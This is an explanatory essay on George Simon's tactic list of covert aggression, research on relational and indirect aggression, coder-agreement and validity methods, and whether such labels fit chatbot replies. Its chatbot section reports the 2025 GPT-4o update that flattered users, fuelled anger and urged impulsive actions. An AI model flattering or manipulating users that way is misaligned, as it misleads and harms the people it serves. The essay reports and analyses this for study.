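# Covert and relational aggression: the tactic lists, their evidence, and whether they describe chatbots

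## What the tactic lists are and what it takes to test one

The American clinical psychologist George Simon uses the term "covert aggression" to mean fighting to win or to control someone while concealing the aggressive intent. His 1996 self-help book about manipulative people, *In Sheep's Clothing*, sets out the idea and includes a tactic list, which names manipulative moves and briefly defines each one. Simon drew up the list from clinical experience. Other clinicians and advice writers have published their own lists, and researchers have since used such lists to label conversations.

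An invented quarrel illustrates three of the tactics. Dana tells her partner Chris that he mocked her in front of their friends at dinner and that it hurt. Chris says it was only a joke and nobody else gave it a thought. This is minimization, presenting one's harmful act as less serious than it was. Dana answers that two of the friends texted her to ask if she was all right. Chris asks why she is always on her phone these days, and they argue about phones for a while. This is diversion, changing the subject to avoid the one raised. When Dana gets back to the dinner, Chris says that he worked all weekend to pay for it and that apparently nothing he does is enough for her, and Dana apologizes. This is guilt-tripping, making someone feel selfish or uncaring so that they give way.

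The labels are easy to apply here because the story includes the facts. If the joke had been mild, the friends had texted about something else, and Dana had been looking for a fight all week, Chris could have said "it was only a joke" in the same tone, and it would have been a fair description. Each name on a tactic list covers both what someone says and their purpose in saying it, and an outsider usually knows only what was said.

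### Casework and classrooms

Simon's list came out of his clinical practice. He told the interviewer Michael Frank, in *The Psychology of Manipulation*, that people kept arriving depressed and confused, feeling crazy, with someone in their lives whom they distrusted without being able to say why. His publisher, Parkhurst Brothers, puts his clinical experience at thirty years on its page for *In Sheep's Clothing*. Casework is good for discovering patterns that patients cannot name themselves, but much worse for showing how common a pattern is or how often the same words are innocent. When Frank asked whether manipulative people grow out of it, Simon replied that he knew only the people who came to him, so his experience was biased, and that he knew of no objective research. The list has the same limitation, because someone whose partner said "you're making too much of this", and was right,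 has little reason to see a therapist.

Developmental psychologists measured hidden aggression, mostly in schools, by asking pupils which classmates start rumours or shut others out. They compared the results with those for open aggression, meaning physical or verbal attacks that the target can recognise as attacks. Their main concept, relational aggression, is harming someone by damaging, or threatening to damage, their relationships, acceptance or inclusion. Some researchers instead use the term indirect aggression, which means harming someone by roundabout means, often through other people, so that the attacker may stay unidentified. Archer and Coyne (2005), in *An Integrated Review of Indirect, Relational, and Social Aggression*, concluded that the competing names cover essentially one form of aggression, which people use when a direct attack would be too risky or harmful for them. They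 also reported that girls may be just as aggressive as boys once researchers count gossip and rumours. Simon had expected a sex difference among his own clients and found little, but a clinic's caseload cannot settle the question, and surveys of whole classrooms are better suited to it.

Little of the school research applies to Chris, because in the quarrel he tries to influence Dana face to face, without rumours or a go-between. Good measurements of relational aggression are therefore not evidence for the tactics on Simon's list, which need to be tested separately.

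### From a list to a measure

Psychologists have a fairly settled routine for turning an idea into a measure. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eighteen steps. Researchers first define a construct, which is a quantity such as depression or manipulativeness that they cannot observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour. They then write far more items than they will need, and clinical observation is one accepted source. A panel of experts and a handful of people from the target population criticize the items before a large sample answers them and the statistical work begins.

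Under this scheme, a clinical tactic list is a pool of promising items. To test it, researchers must check whether independent labellers give the same behaviour the same name and whether the categories are distinct. They must also check whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts, and whether the labelled behaviour has the claimed effects on people.

### Whether labellers agree

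Coders, or labellers, are people or models that label text using a codebook, a written set of categories and rules. Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent coders' labels match, for example when two coders each read 100 dialogues and decide whether each one contains minimization.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
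| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 dialogues, a raw agreement of 0.80. But two people who both say yes most of the time will often agree by accident. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the usual correction with weighted coins: imagine that each coder tosses a coin that comes up yes exactly as often as that coder said yes, here 70% of the time. Both coins show yes in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the dialogues and both show no in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

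κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders got about halfway, disagreeing a little under half as often as the coins would have. Many researchers interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate". The scale is only a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that relies on it, acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, is calculated as if all coders shared one coin, with a correction for small samples. For this table, alpha is 0.53.

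Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a label is rare, as many tactics probably are in ordinary talk. Suppose that, in 100 dialogues, both coders find guilt-tripping in 2, each alone finds it in 4 more, and neither finds it in the other 90. Raw agreement rises to 0.92, but chance agreement is 0.89, so kappa falls to 0.29. The coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 dialogues that at least one of them flagged. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on the positive cases separately, since many easy negatives can hide a lot of disagreement about the positives.

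### Agreement on the wrong thing

Coders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement shows reliability but not construct validity, meaning that the measure captures what it is named for. He cites an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The experimenters knew which couples had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither correlated above about 0.12 with whether the couples had exchanged details. In Pita's interpretation, both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it was weakly associated with attraction.

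Tactic lists invite this kind of shortcut. *This Is How To Deal With Passive Aggressive People* (2018), a blog post that draws on Simon's book, advises readers to detect minimization by listening for "just" and "only". Two coders who followed that advice would have a high kappa, but they would flag a colleague who accurately says that a report is only two days late as well as Chris's "only a joke".

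Pita proposes breaking a concept into its parts, linking each part to a passage in the text, and stating the rule that combines them. For minimization, a coder would have to establish that the speaker did something harmful and that the speaker's account makes the harm seem smaller than it was. If the transcript doesn't show how large the harm was, a careful coder has to leave the label undecided.

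When language models do the coding, the wording of the instructions can also change what they count. In studies that Pita reviews, when GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of several moral themes, it found about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as concerning authority. When the prompt listed all the themes together, it applied the authority label so freely that fewer than one in five of those labels were correct. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a survey of work in eight leading journals that uses language models as measuring instruments, found that validation focuses mostly on a single aspect of construct validity.

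### Separate categories, predictions and effects

Researchers often use factor analysis to examine whether guilt-tripping and playing the victim, for example, are two tactics or one. Several hundred people might rate twenty items on how often their partner does things such as bringing up past favours or changing the subject under criticism. Factor analysis takes the correlations among these ratings and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for them. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. Stefana and colleagues regard loadings under 0.30 as too weak, and an item that loads on two factors as a possible sign that the categories overlap. Exploratory factor analysis derives groups of items from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests groups that the researchers chose beforehand, preferably on new people.

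The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues used this method to study manipulation in close relationships. They first found six tactics (charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, regression and debasement) and later twelve. Neither set includes minimization or diversion, perhaps only because the questionnaires had no items about them. Factor analysis can only group the items it is given.

A list might still be useful even if its items don't form neat factors. Stefana and colleagues distinguish a scale, whose items all reflect one hidden trait and so should correlate, from an index, whose items together make up the thing of interest and need not correlate. A tactic list could be an index, because someone who is good at guilt-tripping may never need to minimize. But Simon also describes a covertly aggressive type of person. If that type exists, people who often use one tactic should tend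 to use the others, and a survey could show that they don't.

Scores should also meet the two classic requirements given in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Measures of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs do (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is harder for tactic lists to achieve, because people in miserable relationships may rate their partner badly on every item. A "guilt-tripping score" could then be an indirect measure of how unhappy they are.

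None of this shows that a tactic works, but Simon's account makes a prediction that could be tested. He told Frank that guilt works on conscientious people but not on grandiose narcissists, because they lack the capacity for it. An experimenter could measure people's conscientiousness, randomly assign them to hear the same request with or without a guilt-trip, and see who complies. If the guilt-trip swayed nobody, or swayed everyone equally, that would count against Simon's explanation, no matter how well coders agreed on the label.

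### How a chatbot comes to reply as it does

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer first trains to predict how human writing continues. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in its post on the *persona selection model* that predicting text well includes generating realistic dialogue between people. Such dialogue contains plenty of excuses and sulking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters through this first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The later training starts with examples. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's description of tuning a model on ideal responses that people have written. Developers then adjust the model so that it is more likely to give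 replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. Finally, the company that deploys the chatbot adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which can set a personality or rule out subjects.

Training text, raters' preferences and a company's instructions can each lead a chatbot to produce a sentence that looks like a tactic. A model may continue a lovers' quarrel with "after everything I've done for you" because people write that in such quarrels. Raters may prefer a soothing "it's probably nothing serious" to a blunt answer, and training will then make such minimizing replies more common. A shop's chatbot told not to discuss refunds will change the subject when a customer asks for one.

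Ratings had a documented effect of this sort in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that training had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, an explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. The remedies in OpenAI's own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changes to training techniques and system prompts.

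Asking a chatbot about its own manipulativeness is a poor way to study such replies. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), models' scores on personality and attitude questionnaires frequently fail to predict how they behave in interactive tasks. Indirect tests can do better. Scores on one adapted word-association test correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text a model went on to write. No such test exists yet for the tactics on Simon's list, so researchers have to label actual conversations.

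## Covert aggression in George Simon's clinical writing

The tactic list that researchers have borrowed for labelling conversations comes from the ninth chapter of *In Sheep's Clothing*. Simon wrote it to help readers notice manipulation as it happens. The list doesn't depend on his theory of why manipulators behave as they do. A therapist could find "guilt-tripping" a useful name and still think, contrary to Simon, that most people who guilt-trip are afraid of losing something.

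### Simon and his patients

Simon earned his doctorate at Texas Tech University and, according to his website, has studied disturbed characters for more than 45 years. In the preface to the 2010 edition (published in Bulgarian as *Манипулаторите*, 2014), he writes that his private practice included people hurt by manipulators as well as manipulators themselves, who came when their usual ways of getting others to meet their demands had stopped working. He has also worked for the Arkansas prison system, where he spent six years overseeing risk assessments of registered sex offenders.

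Simon changed the names, occupations and places in the book's cases. Most of his examples come from four cases. Joe insists that his daughter Lisa get straight A's and overrides the doubts of his wife, Mary. Amanda, who is in trouble at school, complains that her teacher and her mother, Jenny, both hate her. James, a minister, neglects his family while he pursues a seat on his church's Elders' Council. Al, a boss, reassures his salesman Don while planning to replace him.

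### Open and covert aggression

Simon uses "aggression" broadly, for the energy people put into surviving, getting ahead, securing what they want and removing whatever stands in the way. Fighting in this sense can be healthy. He calls it assertive when people pursue a real need while respecting others' rights, and aggressive when they fight needlessly or with little concern for the effect on others. Aggression can be open or covert. Simon writes that most people are covertly aggressive occasionally, but only those who habitually prefer covert aggression have what he calls a covert-aggressive personality.

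Psychologists usually reserve "aggression" for behaviour meant to harm someone. In Simon's sense, Joe would count as aggressive if he pushed ahead regardless of the effect on Mary, even if he did not want to hurt her. Calling Joe covertly aggressive therefore involves three judgements: that he is fighting for something, that he is fighting unfairly, and that he is hiding it.

Simon gives four reasons why targets miss covert aggression. They have no clear evidence for their suspicion. The tactics look like hurt, concern or self-defence, and upset the target enough to make clear thinking difficult. A skilled manipulator knows the target's weak spots, sometimes better than the target does. And popular psychology has taught people to look for the fear or emotional pain behind bad behaviour, so they distrust their own harsher impression.

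### The eighteen tactics

A blog for abuse survivors reposted a long excerpt from the book, apparently from the first edition, as *Manipulative People* (2018). In it, Simon defines fourteen tactics. In a 2011 Goodreads review of the book, a reader named Tatiana counted eighteen. The additional four are evasion, feigning innocence, feigning ignorance or confusion, and brandishing anger. The table combines both sources and groups the tactics by what they do for the person using them, though Simon does not group them this way.

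| Purpose | Tactic | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Escape blame** | Denial | Refusing to admit having done something harmful |
| | Minimization | Presenting one's harmful act as less serious than it was |
| | Rationalization | Offering an excuse that makes just enough sense to pass |
| | Lying | Telling falsehoods, or distorting or leaving out part of the truth |
| | Diversion | Moving the conversation to another subject to escape the one raised |
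| | Evasion | Answering vaguely or beside the point so that the question stays unanswered |
| | Selective inattention | Ignoring warnings, pleas or wishes that get in the way |
| | Projecting the blame | Finding someone else to hold responsible |
| | Feigning innocence | Acting as if the harm was an accident or never happened |
| | Feigning ignorance or confusion | Pretending not to know or understand what the other person means |
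| **Put the other on the defensive** | Covert intimidation | Making veiled threats |
| | Guilt-tripping | Making someone feel selfish or uncaring so that they give way |
| | Shaming | Using sarcasm and put-downs to make someone feel inadequate |
| | Vilifying the victim | Casting the target as the attacker, so that one's own attack looks like self-defence |
| | Brandishing anger | Flaring up when confronted so that the other person backs off |
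| **Win sympathy or trust** | Playing the victim | Presenting oneself as suffering in order to get something |
| | Playing the servant | Passing off a selfish aim as service to someone else or to a cause |
| | Seduction | Flattering or supporting someone to gain their trust and loyalty |

Many of these tactics overlap. Simon treats guilt-tripping and shaming as special kinds of covert intimidation, and minimization as denial coupled with rationalization. He includes vague replies to direct questions under lying, though they would also be evasion. When Joe tells Mary that any good parent would do as he is doing, Simon finds rationalization, guilt-tripping and shaming in the same speech. Researchers who adapt the list have to change some of its categories. *MentalManip* (2024), a dataset of labelled dialogues, classifies pretended confusion as denial and inattention as evasion.

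As in Dana and Chris's quarrel, the labels can be applied safely only once the facts are known. In one of Simon's own examples, Joe was considering whether to accept the assessment by Lisa's school. He remarked that he wasn't sure what kind of doctor Simon was, and added that nobody could rule out a learning disability without testing for one. Simon took this as an attempt to shame Mary into agreeing. The remark about Simon's credentials was rude, but a worried father with no hidden aim might also ask for a test after his daughter's grades had dropped.

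In his discussion of diversion, Simon tells readers they can safely assume that anyone who doesn't answer a question directly is trying to evade them. His evidence is a conversation in which he asked his son whether he had brought his schoolbooks home, and the boy replied that a test had been moved to Friday. Simon had grounds for judging that reply because he knew his son and the house rule about books, and he could check the schoolbag. But readers who applied his advice to everyone would also accuse people who had misheard the question or were preoccupied with something else, such as a test.

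### The weaknesses manipulators exploit

Simon names five traits that make people easier to manipulate. Naive people find it hard to believe that anyone could be so ruthless. Over-conscientious people judge themselves severely and accept blame that belongs to others. People with low self-confidence doubt their right to object, and emotionally dependent people need approval too much to risk losing it. People who over-intellectualize look for an understandable reason for hurtful behaviour instead of responding to it. An EBSCO reference article similarly describes likely targets as unassertive people who avoid confrontation, are eager to please and have low self-esteem.

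The traits extend Simon's point that guilt works only on conscientious people. Flattery, for example, works only on someone who wants approval. But the traits also include over-intellectualization, so if Mary wonders whether Joe had an innocent reason for what he said, Simon's scheme can treat her wondering as a weakness that Joe exploits. Sometimes it is, but at other times it is the only thing that would stop her from accusing him wrongly.

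### Simon's argument about defence mechanisms

Therapists have traditionally treated denial and rationalization as defence mechanisms, automatic mental habits that protect a person from painful feelings such as shame. Simon argues against this in three steps:

1. Manipulative people are not anxious people protecting themselves.
2. Their denials and excuses are therefore moves in a fight, and not unconscious defences.
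3. Therapy aimed at their hidden insecurity therefore misses what they are doing.

Simon supports the first step with a historical argument. In his view, Freud saw a small group of extremely inhibited patients in a repressive age and wrongly generalized from them to everybody. Simon believes that severe neurosis has become rare in a more permissive age, and that therapists now mostly see people with too little restraint. He bases this on the change in social climate and gives no figures for either condition. He also told Frank that the saying "only hurt people hurt people" insults the hundreds of deeply hurt people he has met who would never harm anyone. Their existence shows that being hurt is not enough to make someone a manipulator, but manipulators may still have been hurt.

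Some research suggests that callousness and self-doubt can go together. *I'm OK, I'm OK* (McGregor, Nail and colleagues, 2013) found that praise made narcissists indifferent to other people's suffering if they had low implicit self-esteem, meaning poor automatic feelings about themselves. *Low Power and High Psychopathy* links psychological aggression between partners to a combination of low power and psychopathic traits. Simon would expect the psychopathic traits to matter, but his theory gives less reason to expect low power to matter. Neither result is conclusive, because the first concerns indifference rather than manipulation, and the aggression questionnaire in the second includes open aggression, such as threats to hit or throw something.

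Simon could reply that he says only that such people are not *primarily* defending themselves when they use a tactic, so a frightened person can still be attacking. That makes the first step easier to accept but much weaker. Hidden insecurity may then be real, and the disagreement is about whether it explains a particular denial.

Simon uses the story of James, a minister, to show that manipulators know what they are doing. James denied that he was neglecting his family until he learned that trouble in his marriage might keep him from getting the seat he wanted. He then found time for a weekend away from his ministry. Simon concludes that James had known all along what would help or hurt his cause. But people also adjust to rewards without planning to, as when a child who has learned that tears end a scolding still cries sincerely.

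Simon seems to have become more certain over the years that manipulators act knowingly. In the reposted excerpt, he writes that a denial can be a lie to oneself as well as to others, and he calls rationalization an excuse for harmful behaviour. In the version quoted in *This Is How To Deal With Passive Aggressive People*, he calls it an excuse for "what they know is an inappropriate or harmful behavior". In the interview with Frank, 22 years after the first edition, he said that manipulators know exactly what they are doing, since otherwise they wouldn't be doing it, which is circular reasoning.

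Other clinicians disagree with him. The therapist Darlene Lancer, in *Mental Health & Relationships*, accepts that some people play the victim deliberately but thinks the behaviour is more often unconscious and automatic, like most defences. This too is a clinician's impression. *Covert Tactics Manipulators Use to Control and Confuse You*, from What Is Codependency, describes both deliberate denial, as when someone knowingly disclaims a promise, and unconscious denial, as when someone has not yet faced an addiction. If both occur, a therapist has to find out which one a patient is using.

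When Jenny asked whether Amanda might really believe that her mother hated her, Simon answered that it was almost irrelevant, because the accusation worked on Jenny either way. He likewise advises readers to "judge actions, not intentions." That may well be good advice for Jenny, who has to decide how to respond to her daughter. But covert aggression is supposed to be aggression with a concealed intent. If Amanda's beliefs and intentions don't matter, the concept covers anything that has the same effect, a much larger category that could more easily include a chatbot's behavior.

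Simon's argument about therapy rests mainly on his own practice. He writes that he tried several approaches, that victims felt a little better but gained little power to change the relationship, and that no approach worked with every manipulator. Hardly any treatment works with every patient, so this does little to explain why the approaches failed. He proposes an alternative in a later book, *Character Disturbance*. A commenter summarises it in *Covert aggression is not the same as passive aggression* (2013), on a blog about abuse in churches. According to the summary, Simon advises therapists to take charge quickly, accept nothing at face value and challenge distorted thinking as soon as it appears. He also tells them to look for change on the spot, because these patients already see what they are doing but disagree that they should stop.

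A therapist who accepts nothing at face value could have trouble discovering a mistake. If a patient says he is frightened, the therapist may hear another attempt to play the victim. Simon limits the advice by accepting that the traditional view fits people with a working conscience who are in conflict with themselves. The treatment then depends on sorting patients correctly at the start, and his list has not been tested for this. He also told Frank that he couldn't count the people who had walked out of his office and come back decades later, after failed marriages and broken careers, feeling empty and finally willing to listen. For them at least, distress seems to have affected when treatment could begin. A better test would randomly assign manipulative patients to confrontational therapy or to therapy that explores their insecurities, and then ask both the patients and their partners what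 had changed.

### Passive aggression and other uses of "covert"

Simon complains that people say "passive-aggressive" when they mean covertly aggressive. He uses "passive aggression" for aggression through *not* doing something, such as refusing to cooperate, sulking, leaving questions unanswered, or conveniently forgetting a chore. Covert aggression is active but hidden. Counseling Today's *Understanding passive aggression* (2006) reprints a clear example of the passive kind, in which an employee called Ben got back at his boss by doing nothing, so that the boss arrived at a meeting unprepared. Al, by contrast, has to reassure Don to keep him from asking about his job.

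The wrong label can cause practical harm. One commenter on Crying Out for Justice wrote that well-meaning advisers had told her former husband he was passive-aggressive. He then read books on the subject and insisted he was working on it, while refusing to acknowledge the domestic violence.

Other writers draw the boundary between passive and covert aggression differently. *Passive-aggressive behavior* (Thomas, 2023) defines passive aggression as a covert expression of anger, often towards someone in authority. For *Development and Validation of a Measure of Passive Aggression Traits*, Lim and Suh (2022) gathered descriptions from 20 experts, had five experts review the items twice, and tested the resulting questionnaire on 408 Korean adults. Its three parts measure inducing criticism, avoiding or ignoring people, and sabotage, which can be quite active. Simon's own list is also unclear about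 the boundary, since it counts selective inattention as a covert tactic while he gives refusing to answer as an example of passive aggression. Purpose may separate the two better than activity does. Ben wants to get even, while Amanda ignores her teachers so she can keep doing as she likes.

Research on delinquency uses "covert" differently, for antisocial behaviour such as theft, truancy, lying and vandalism committed out of sight. A thief hides the act, but a victim who notices the missing wallet has no doubt that someone did wrong. Simon uses the word for aggression, also including lying, that the victim sees or hears without being sure of its purpose.

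The closest research use of the phrase "covert aggression" comes from a Finnish study, *Sex differences in covert aggression among adults* (Björkqvist, Österman and Lagerspetz, 1994), which examined two forms. Social manipulation harms someone through gossip, insinuation or exclusion, so it belongs with indirect aggression. Rational-appearing aggression disguises hostility as reasonable argument or fair criticism, as when a colleague keeps interrupting someone and finding fault with their work, supposedly for the good of the project. This form is much closer to Simon's rationalization and shaming because the attacker can use it face to face.

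In a later survey, 169 public-sector employees reported the aggression they had seen and experienced at work. The researchers measured rational-appearing aggression separately from direct overt, indirect manipulative and covert insinuative aggression, and examined whether being a target was related to well-being. Surveys like this avoid the bias of a clinic's caseload but still depend on the target's judgement that the criticism was hostile. *Sex Differences in Indirect Aggression* (2006) describes the evidence for a sex difference in indirect aggression among adults as equivocal, although nearly all the adult studies found one in physical aggression. Simon's clinical impression that men and women use the tactics about equally does not conflict with this evidence.

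### Three other practitioner lists

Simon names the psychiatrist Samuel Yochelson and the psychologist Stanton Samenow among the few who saw the need for a new approach to disturbed characters before he did. *The Criminal Personality*, their work on offenders at a psychiatric hospital in Washington, describes ways offenders obstruct an interview, including vagueness, minimization, diversion and selective attention. All four have counterparts on Simon's list. However, minimization is easier to establish in an interview with a convicted offender than in a quarrel between spouses, because the interviewer often has a court record to compare with the offender's account.

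The social worker Susan Forward popularized the term "emotional blackmail" for controlling people through fear, obligation and guilt. Her scheme sorts manipulation by the feelings it produces in the target. Fear corresponds roughly to Simon's covert intimidation, while obligation and guilt correspond roughly to his guilt-tripping. Her scheme has no obvious place for minimization or diversion, which can work without making anyone feel afraid or guilty.

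In the late 1970s, the Norwegian social psychologist Berit Ås described five "master suppression techniques": making someone invisible, ridiculing them, withholding information, putting them in a double bind and shaming them. A person in a double bind is blamed whatever she does. She might be called neglectful if she works late and uncommitted if she goes home. Ås wanted to help women recognise these techniques in settings such as political debates. She attributed them to the power of a dominant group, whereas Simon attributes similar behaviour to individual character. A man who talks over the only woman on a committee could be using one of Ås's techniques without having a covert-aggressive personality, and treating his character would do little to change how the committee works.

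### Evidence for the list

Simon's evidence is his casework, the reactions of people at his workshops, and hundreds of calls, letters and emails from readers. He told Frank that the book's lasting sales indicate how widespread the problem is and how well he has described it. About three-quarters of the more than 5,000 ratings on Goodreads give it four or five stars. These responses show that many people find the descriptions familiar and useful. A reader named Tatiana called the book life-changing and wrote that it had made her home much more positive.

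Familiarity is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate, though. Many readers come to the book already suspecting someone, and Simon tells them that their gut feeling is sound and that the other person's explanations are tactics. He reports that readers often feel their intuition was right. Readers whose suspicions were mistaken would probably feel the same, and Simon doesn't hear the suspected person's side.

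No published study appears to have turned Simon's list into a questionnaire and tested it, but researchers have built and tested scales for related ideas. Luo and Wang (2026), in *When leadership turns covert*, developed a measure of manipulation by bosses, which they define as a conscious attempt to change how a subordinate sees reality and themselves, for the boss's selfish ends. Two groups of experts judged the items. An exploratory factor analysis of 249 people's answers reduced the items to ten, and a second used answers from 695 people. Luo and Wang then ran a confirmatory factor analysis on 200 others and compared the scale with related measures in a further 256. However, ten questions can hardly establish that a boss's attempt was conscious, as the definition requires.

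*Classification of Factors Affecting Manipulation Tendencies Using Decision Trees* uses a broader scale, whose 39 items measure people's own tendency to manipulate others. The items form five groups: aggressive manipulation, emotional manipulation, victim selection, self-concealment and strategy use. Concealment is central to Simon's idea, but none of the groups corresponds to a single tactic such as diversion. When the scale's developers first tested it, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items vary together, was 0.92 to 0.95 for the separate groups and 0.90 for the whole scale. Alpha rises with the number of items, so the whole scale should have scored higher than its parts if all the items reflected one trait about equally well. The lower score is weak evidence that people who manipulate in one of these ways are not especially likely to manipulate in the others,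 which would count against a single manipulative type of person.

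## Relational, indirect and social aggression in developmental research

Research on children's aggression long focused on hitting, pushing and name-calling. Researchers considered physical attacks typical of boys, so they often left girls out of their studies. From the late 1980s, several teams began studying how children hurt one another without fighting. They introduced or revived three terms (indirect, relational and social aggression) with overlapping but different definitions.

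### Three definitions

Much of the work on indirect aggression goes back to Lagerspetz, Björkqvist and Peltonen (1988), who asked 167 Finnish schoolchildren aged 11 and 12 to rate how their classmates behaved. In indirect aggression, the attacker harms someone by a roundabout route, which may hide who was responsible. Girls used more indirect aggression than boys, who used more direct aggression, and the sexes differed less in verbal aggression. The girls also had tighter friendship groups, and the researchers suggested that a tight group makes it easier to hurt someone by manipulating her relationships.

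Crick and Grotpeter (1995), in *Relational Aggression, Gender, and Social-Psychological Adjustment*, collected peer nominations from 491 American children in grades three to six. They define aggression as relational when it attacks relationships, whether or not the attacker hides. They reasoned that children who want to hurt someone target what that person cares about. Boys tend to care about dominance, so boys use force against each other, while girls tend to care about closeness, so girls threaten each other's friendships.

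*A Developmental Investigation of Social Aggression Among Children* (Galen and Underwood, 1997) defines social aggression as behaviour aimed at damaging someone's self-esteem, social status or both. The definition includes rumours and exclusion, but also open rejection and hostile faces or gestures.

All three definitions cover a malicious rumour. The table applies them, and Simon's idea of covert aggression, to five invented acts.

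| Act | Indirect | Relational | Social | Covert in Simon's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly starting a rumour that a classmate steals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quietly persuading a stronger friend to hit a classmate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Telling a friend to obey or stay away from the birthday party | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pulling a face whenever a classmate speaks | No | No | Yes | No |
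| Passing off a deliberately cruel remark as "only a joke" | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Pulling a face in front of the whole class could make the target lose friends, which would make it relational too, and the birthday threat could also hurt the friend's self-esteem. But relational aggression clearly doesn't have to be covert, since the birthday threat only works if the friend understands it.

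### One form of aggression or three

Archer and Coyne treat relational, indirect and social aggression as one form because behaviours such as gossip and exclusion serve the same purpose under all three names. The aggressor aims to exclude the victim or lower the victim's social standing when a direct attack would be too risky. They found no equivalent in other species and recommended combining the three lines of research.

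In *We're not friends anymore! unless…*, Coyne, Archer and Eslea (2006) tested more directly whether indirect, relational and social aggression are distinct. They asked adolescents about specific acts of each kind, including how harmful each act was. They found limited evidence for a three-way distinction and concluded that the forms were more similar than different. Girls rated indirect, openly relational and verbal aggression as more harmful than boys did.

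Researchers who prefer the term "relational" can reply that combining the categories hides open attacks, which the term "indirect aggression" describes poorly. Crick, Ostrov and Werner (2006) include direct acts in relational aggression, such as threatening to end a friendship unless a peer does as she is told. Open acts seem to be the usual kind among young children. Swit, Fite and Harty (2025), in *Zooming in on Early Aggression*, cite a study in which parents and teachers more often saw preschoolers tell a child they would no longer play with her than turn others against her.

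Archer and Coyne could answer that even an open threat to end a friendship has milder consequences for the aggressor than a punch. Chatelois, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?*, note that peers and adults often see relational aggression as benign or even normal, so aggressors suffer few consequences. If so, aggressors escape consequences because people tolerate the behaviour, whether or not it is hidden. This preserves the idea of a common purpose, but it makes concealment optional, and concealment defines Simon's concept. A relational aggression score that adds open threats to secret rumours can't show how much of a child's aggression is covert.

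### How peer nomination works

In peer nomination, children name the classmates who behave in a certain way. Crick, Casas and Mosher (1997), in *Relational and Overt Aggression in Preschool*, adapted the method for 65 children aged about three and a half to five and a half, who could not be expected to fill in a form. Each child had two 15-minute interviews about a week apart:

1. The interviewer showed the child photographs of her classmates and asked her to name each one. This confirmed that she recognized them and got her to think about the whole class.
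2. The child practised on pictures of food, such as corn, pizza and spinach, pointing to three foods she liked and three she disliked.
3. The interviewer described a behaviour, such as pushing and shoving, and the child pointed to up to three classmates who did it.
4. The researchers counted the nominations each child received for each behaviour and standardized the counts within the classroom.

Seven of the 17 behaviours were relational, six were openly aggressive and four were kind or helpful. One relational behaviour was telling peers they can't come to your birthday party unless they do what you say. Teachers rated the same children on a separate form, with relational items such as "This child tries to get others to dislike a peer" and openly aggressive items such as "This child kicks or hits others".

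Standardizing makes each score relative to the class. Suppose children in one class receive an average of two nominations for leaving others out, with a standard deviation of two. A girl with six nominations scores (6 − 2) / 2 = 2, or two standard deviations above the class average. In a class with an average of five and the same standard deviation, six nominations would give her a score of only 0.5. Researchers can therefore use the scores to compare children within a class, but not to tell whether one class or age group is more aggressive than another.

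Peer assessment draws on more observers than asking a teacher does, and peers see what happens when adults are absent. Crick and colleagues report that, in studies of schoolchildren, teachers' and peers' assessments of relational aggression correlate and both work better than self-reports. They expected teachers to do relatively well with preschoolers, because children that young are less careful to behave when an adult is watching and may have trouble remembering subtle acts such as exclusion when asked about their peers. The two or three teachers in each classroom met and filled in one form per child by consensus. This pooled their knowledge, but nobody could then calculate how far they would have agreed independently.

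In interviews, Lagerspetz and colleagues in Finland asked girls what they did when they were angry. The girls said that they walked away, tried to talk it over or didn't answer. Asked about *other* girls, they described writing anonymous letters, betraying secrets, criticizing someone's clothes behind her back, and befriending one girl to make another jealous. The researchers thought that people recognize indirect aggression less readily in themselves than in others, which could explain why self-ratings matched peer ratings less well for girls than for boys.

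Classmates can also misjudge each other, though, and peer nomination measures a child's reputation for aggression. A girl who "doesn't answer" may be trying to calm down, while the girl she is ignoring experiences it as punishment. A child whom the others dislike may be nominated for things she rarely does. A child who writes anonymous letters so carefully that nobody suspects her gets no nominations for it, so the method works best when the concealment has partly failed.

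The items also leave out how a child responds when confronted. They describe who gets invited, who gets left out and who gets talked about. A girl could answer every accusation with a denial, an excuse or a change of subject without raising her relational aggression score.

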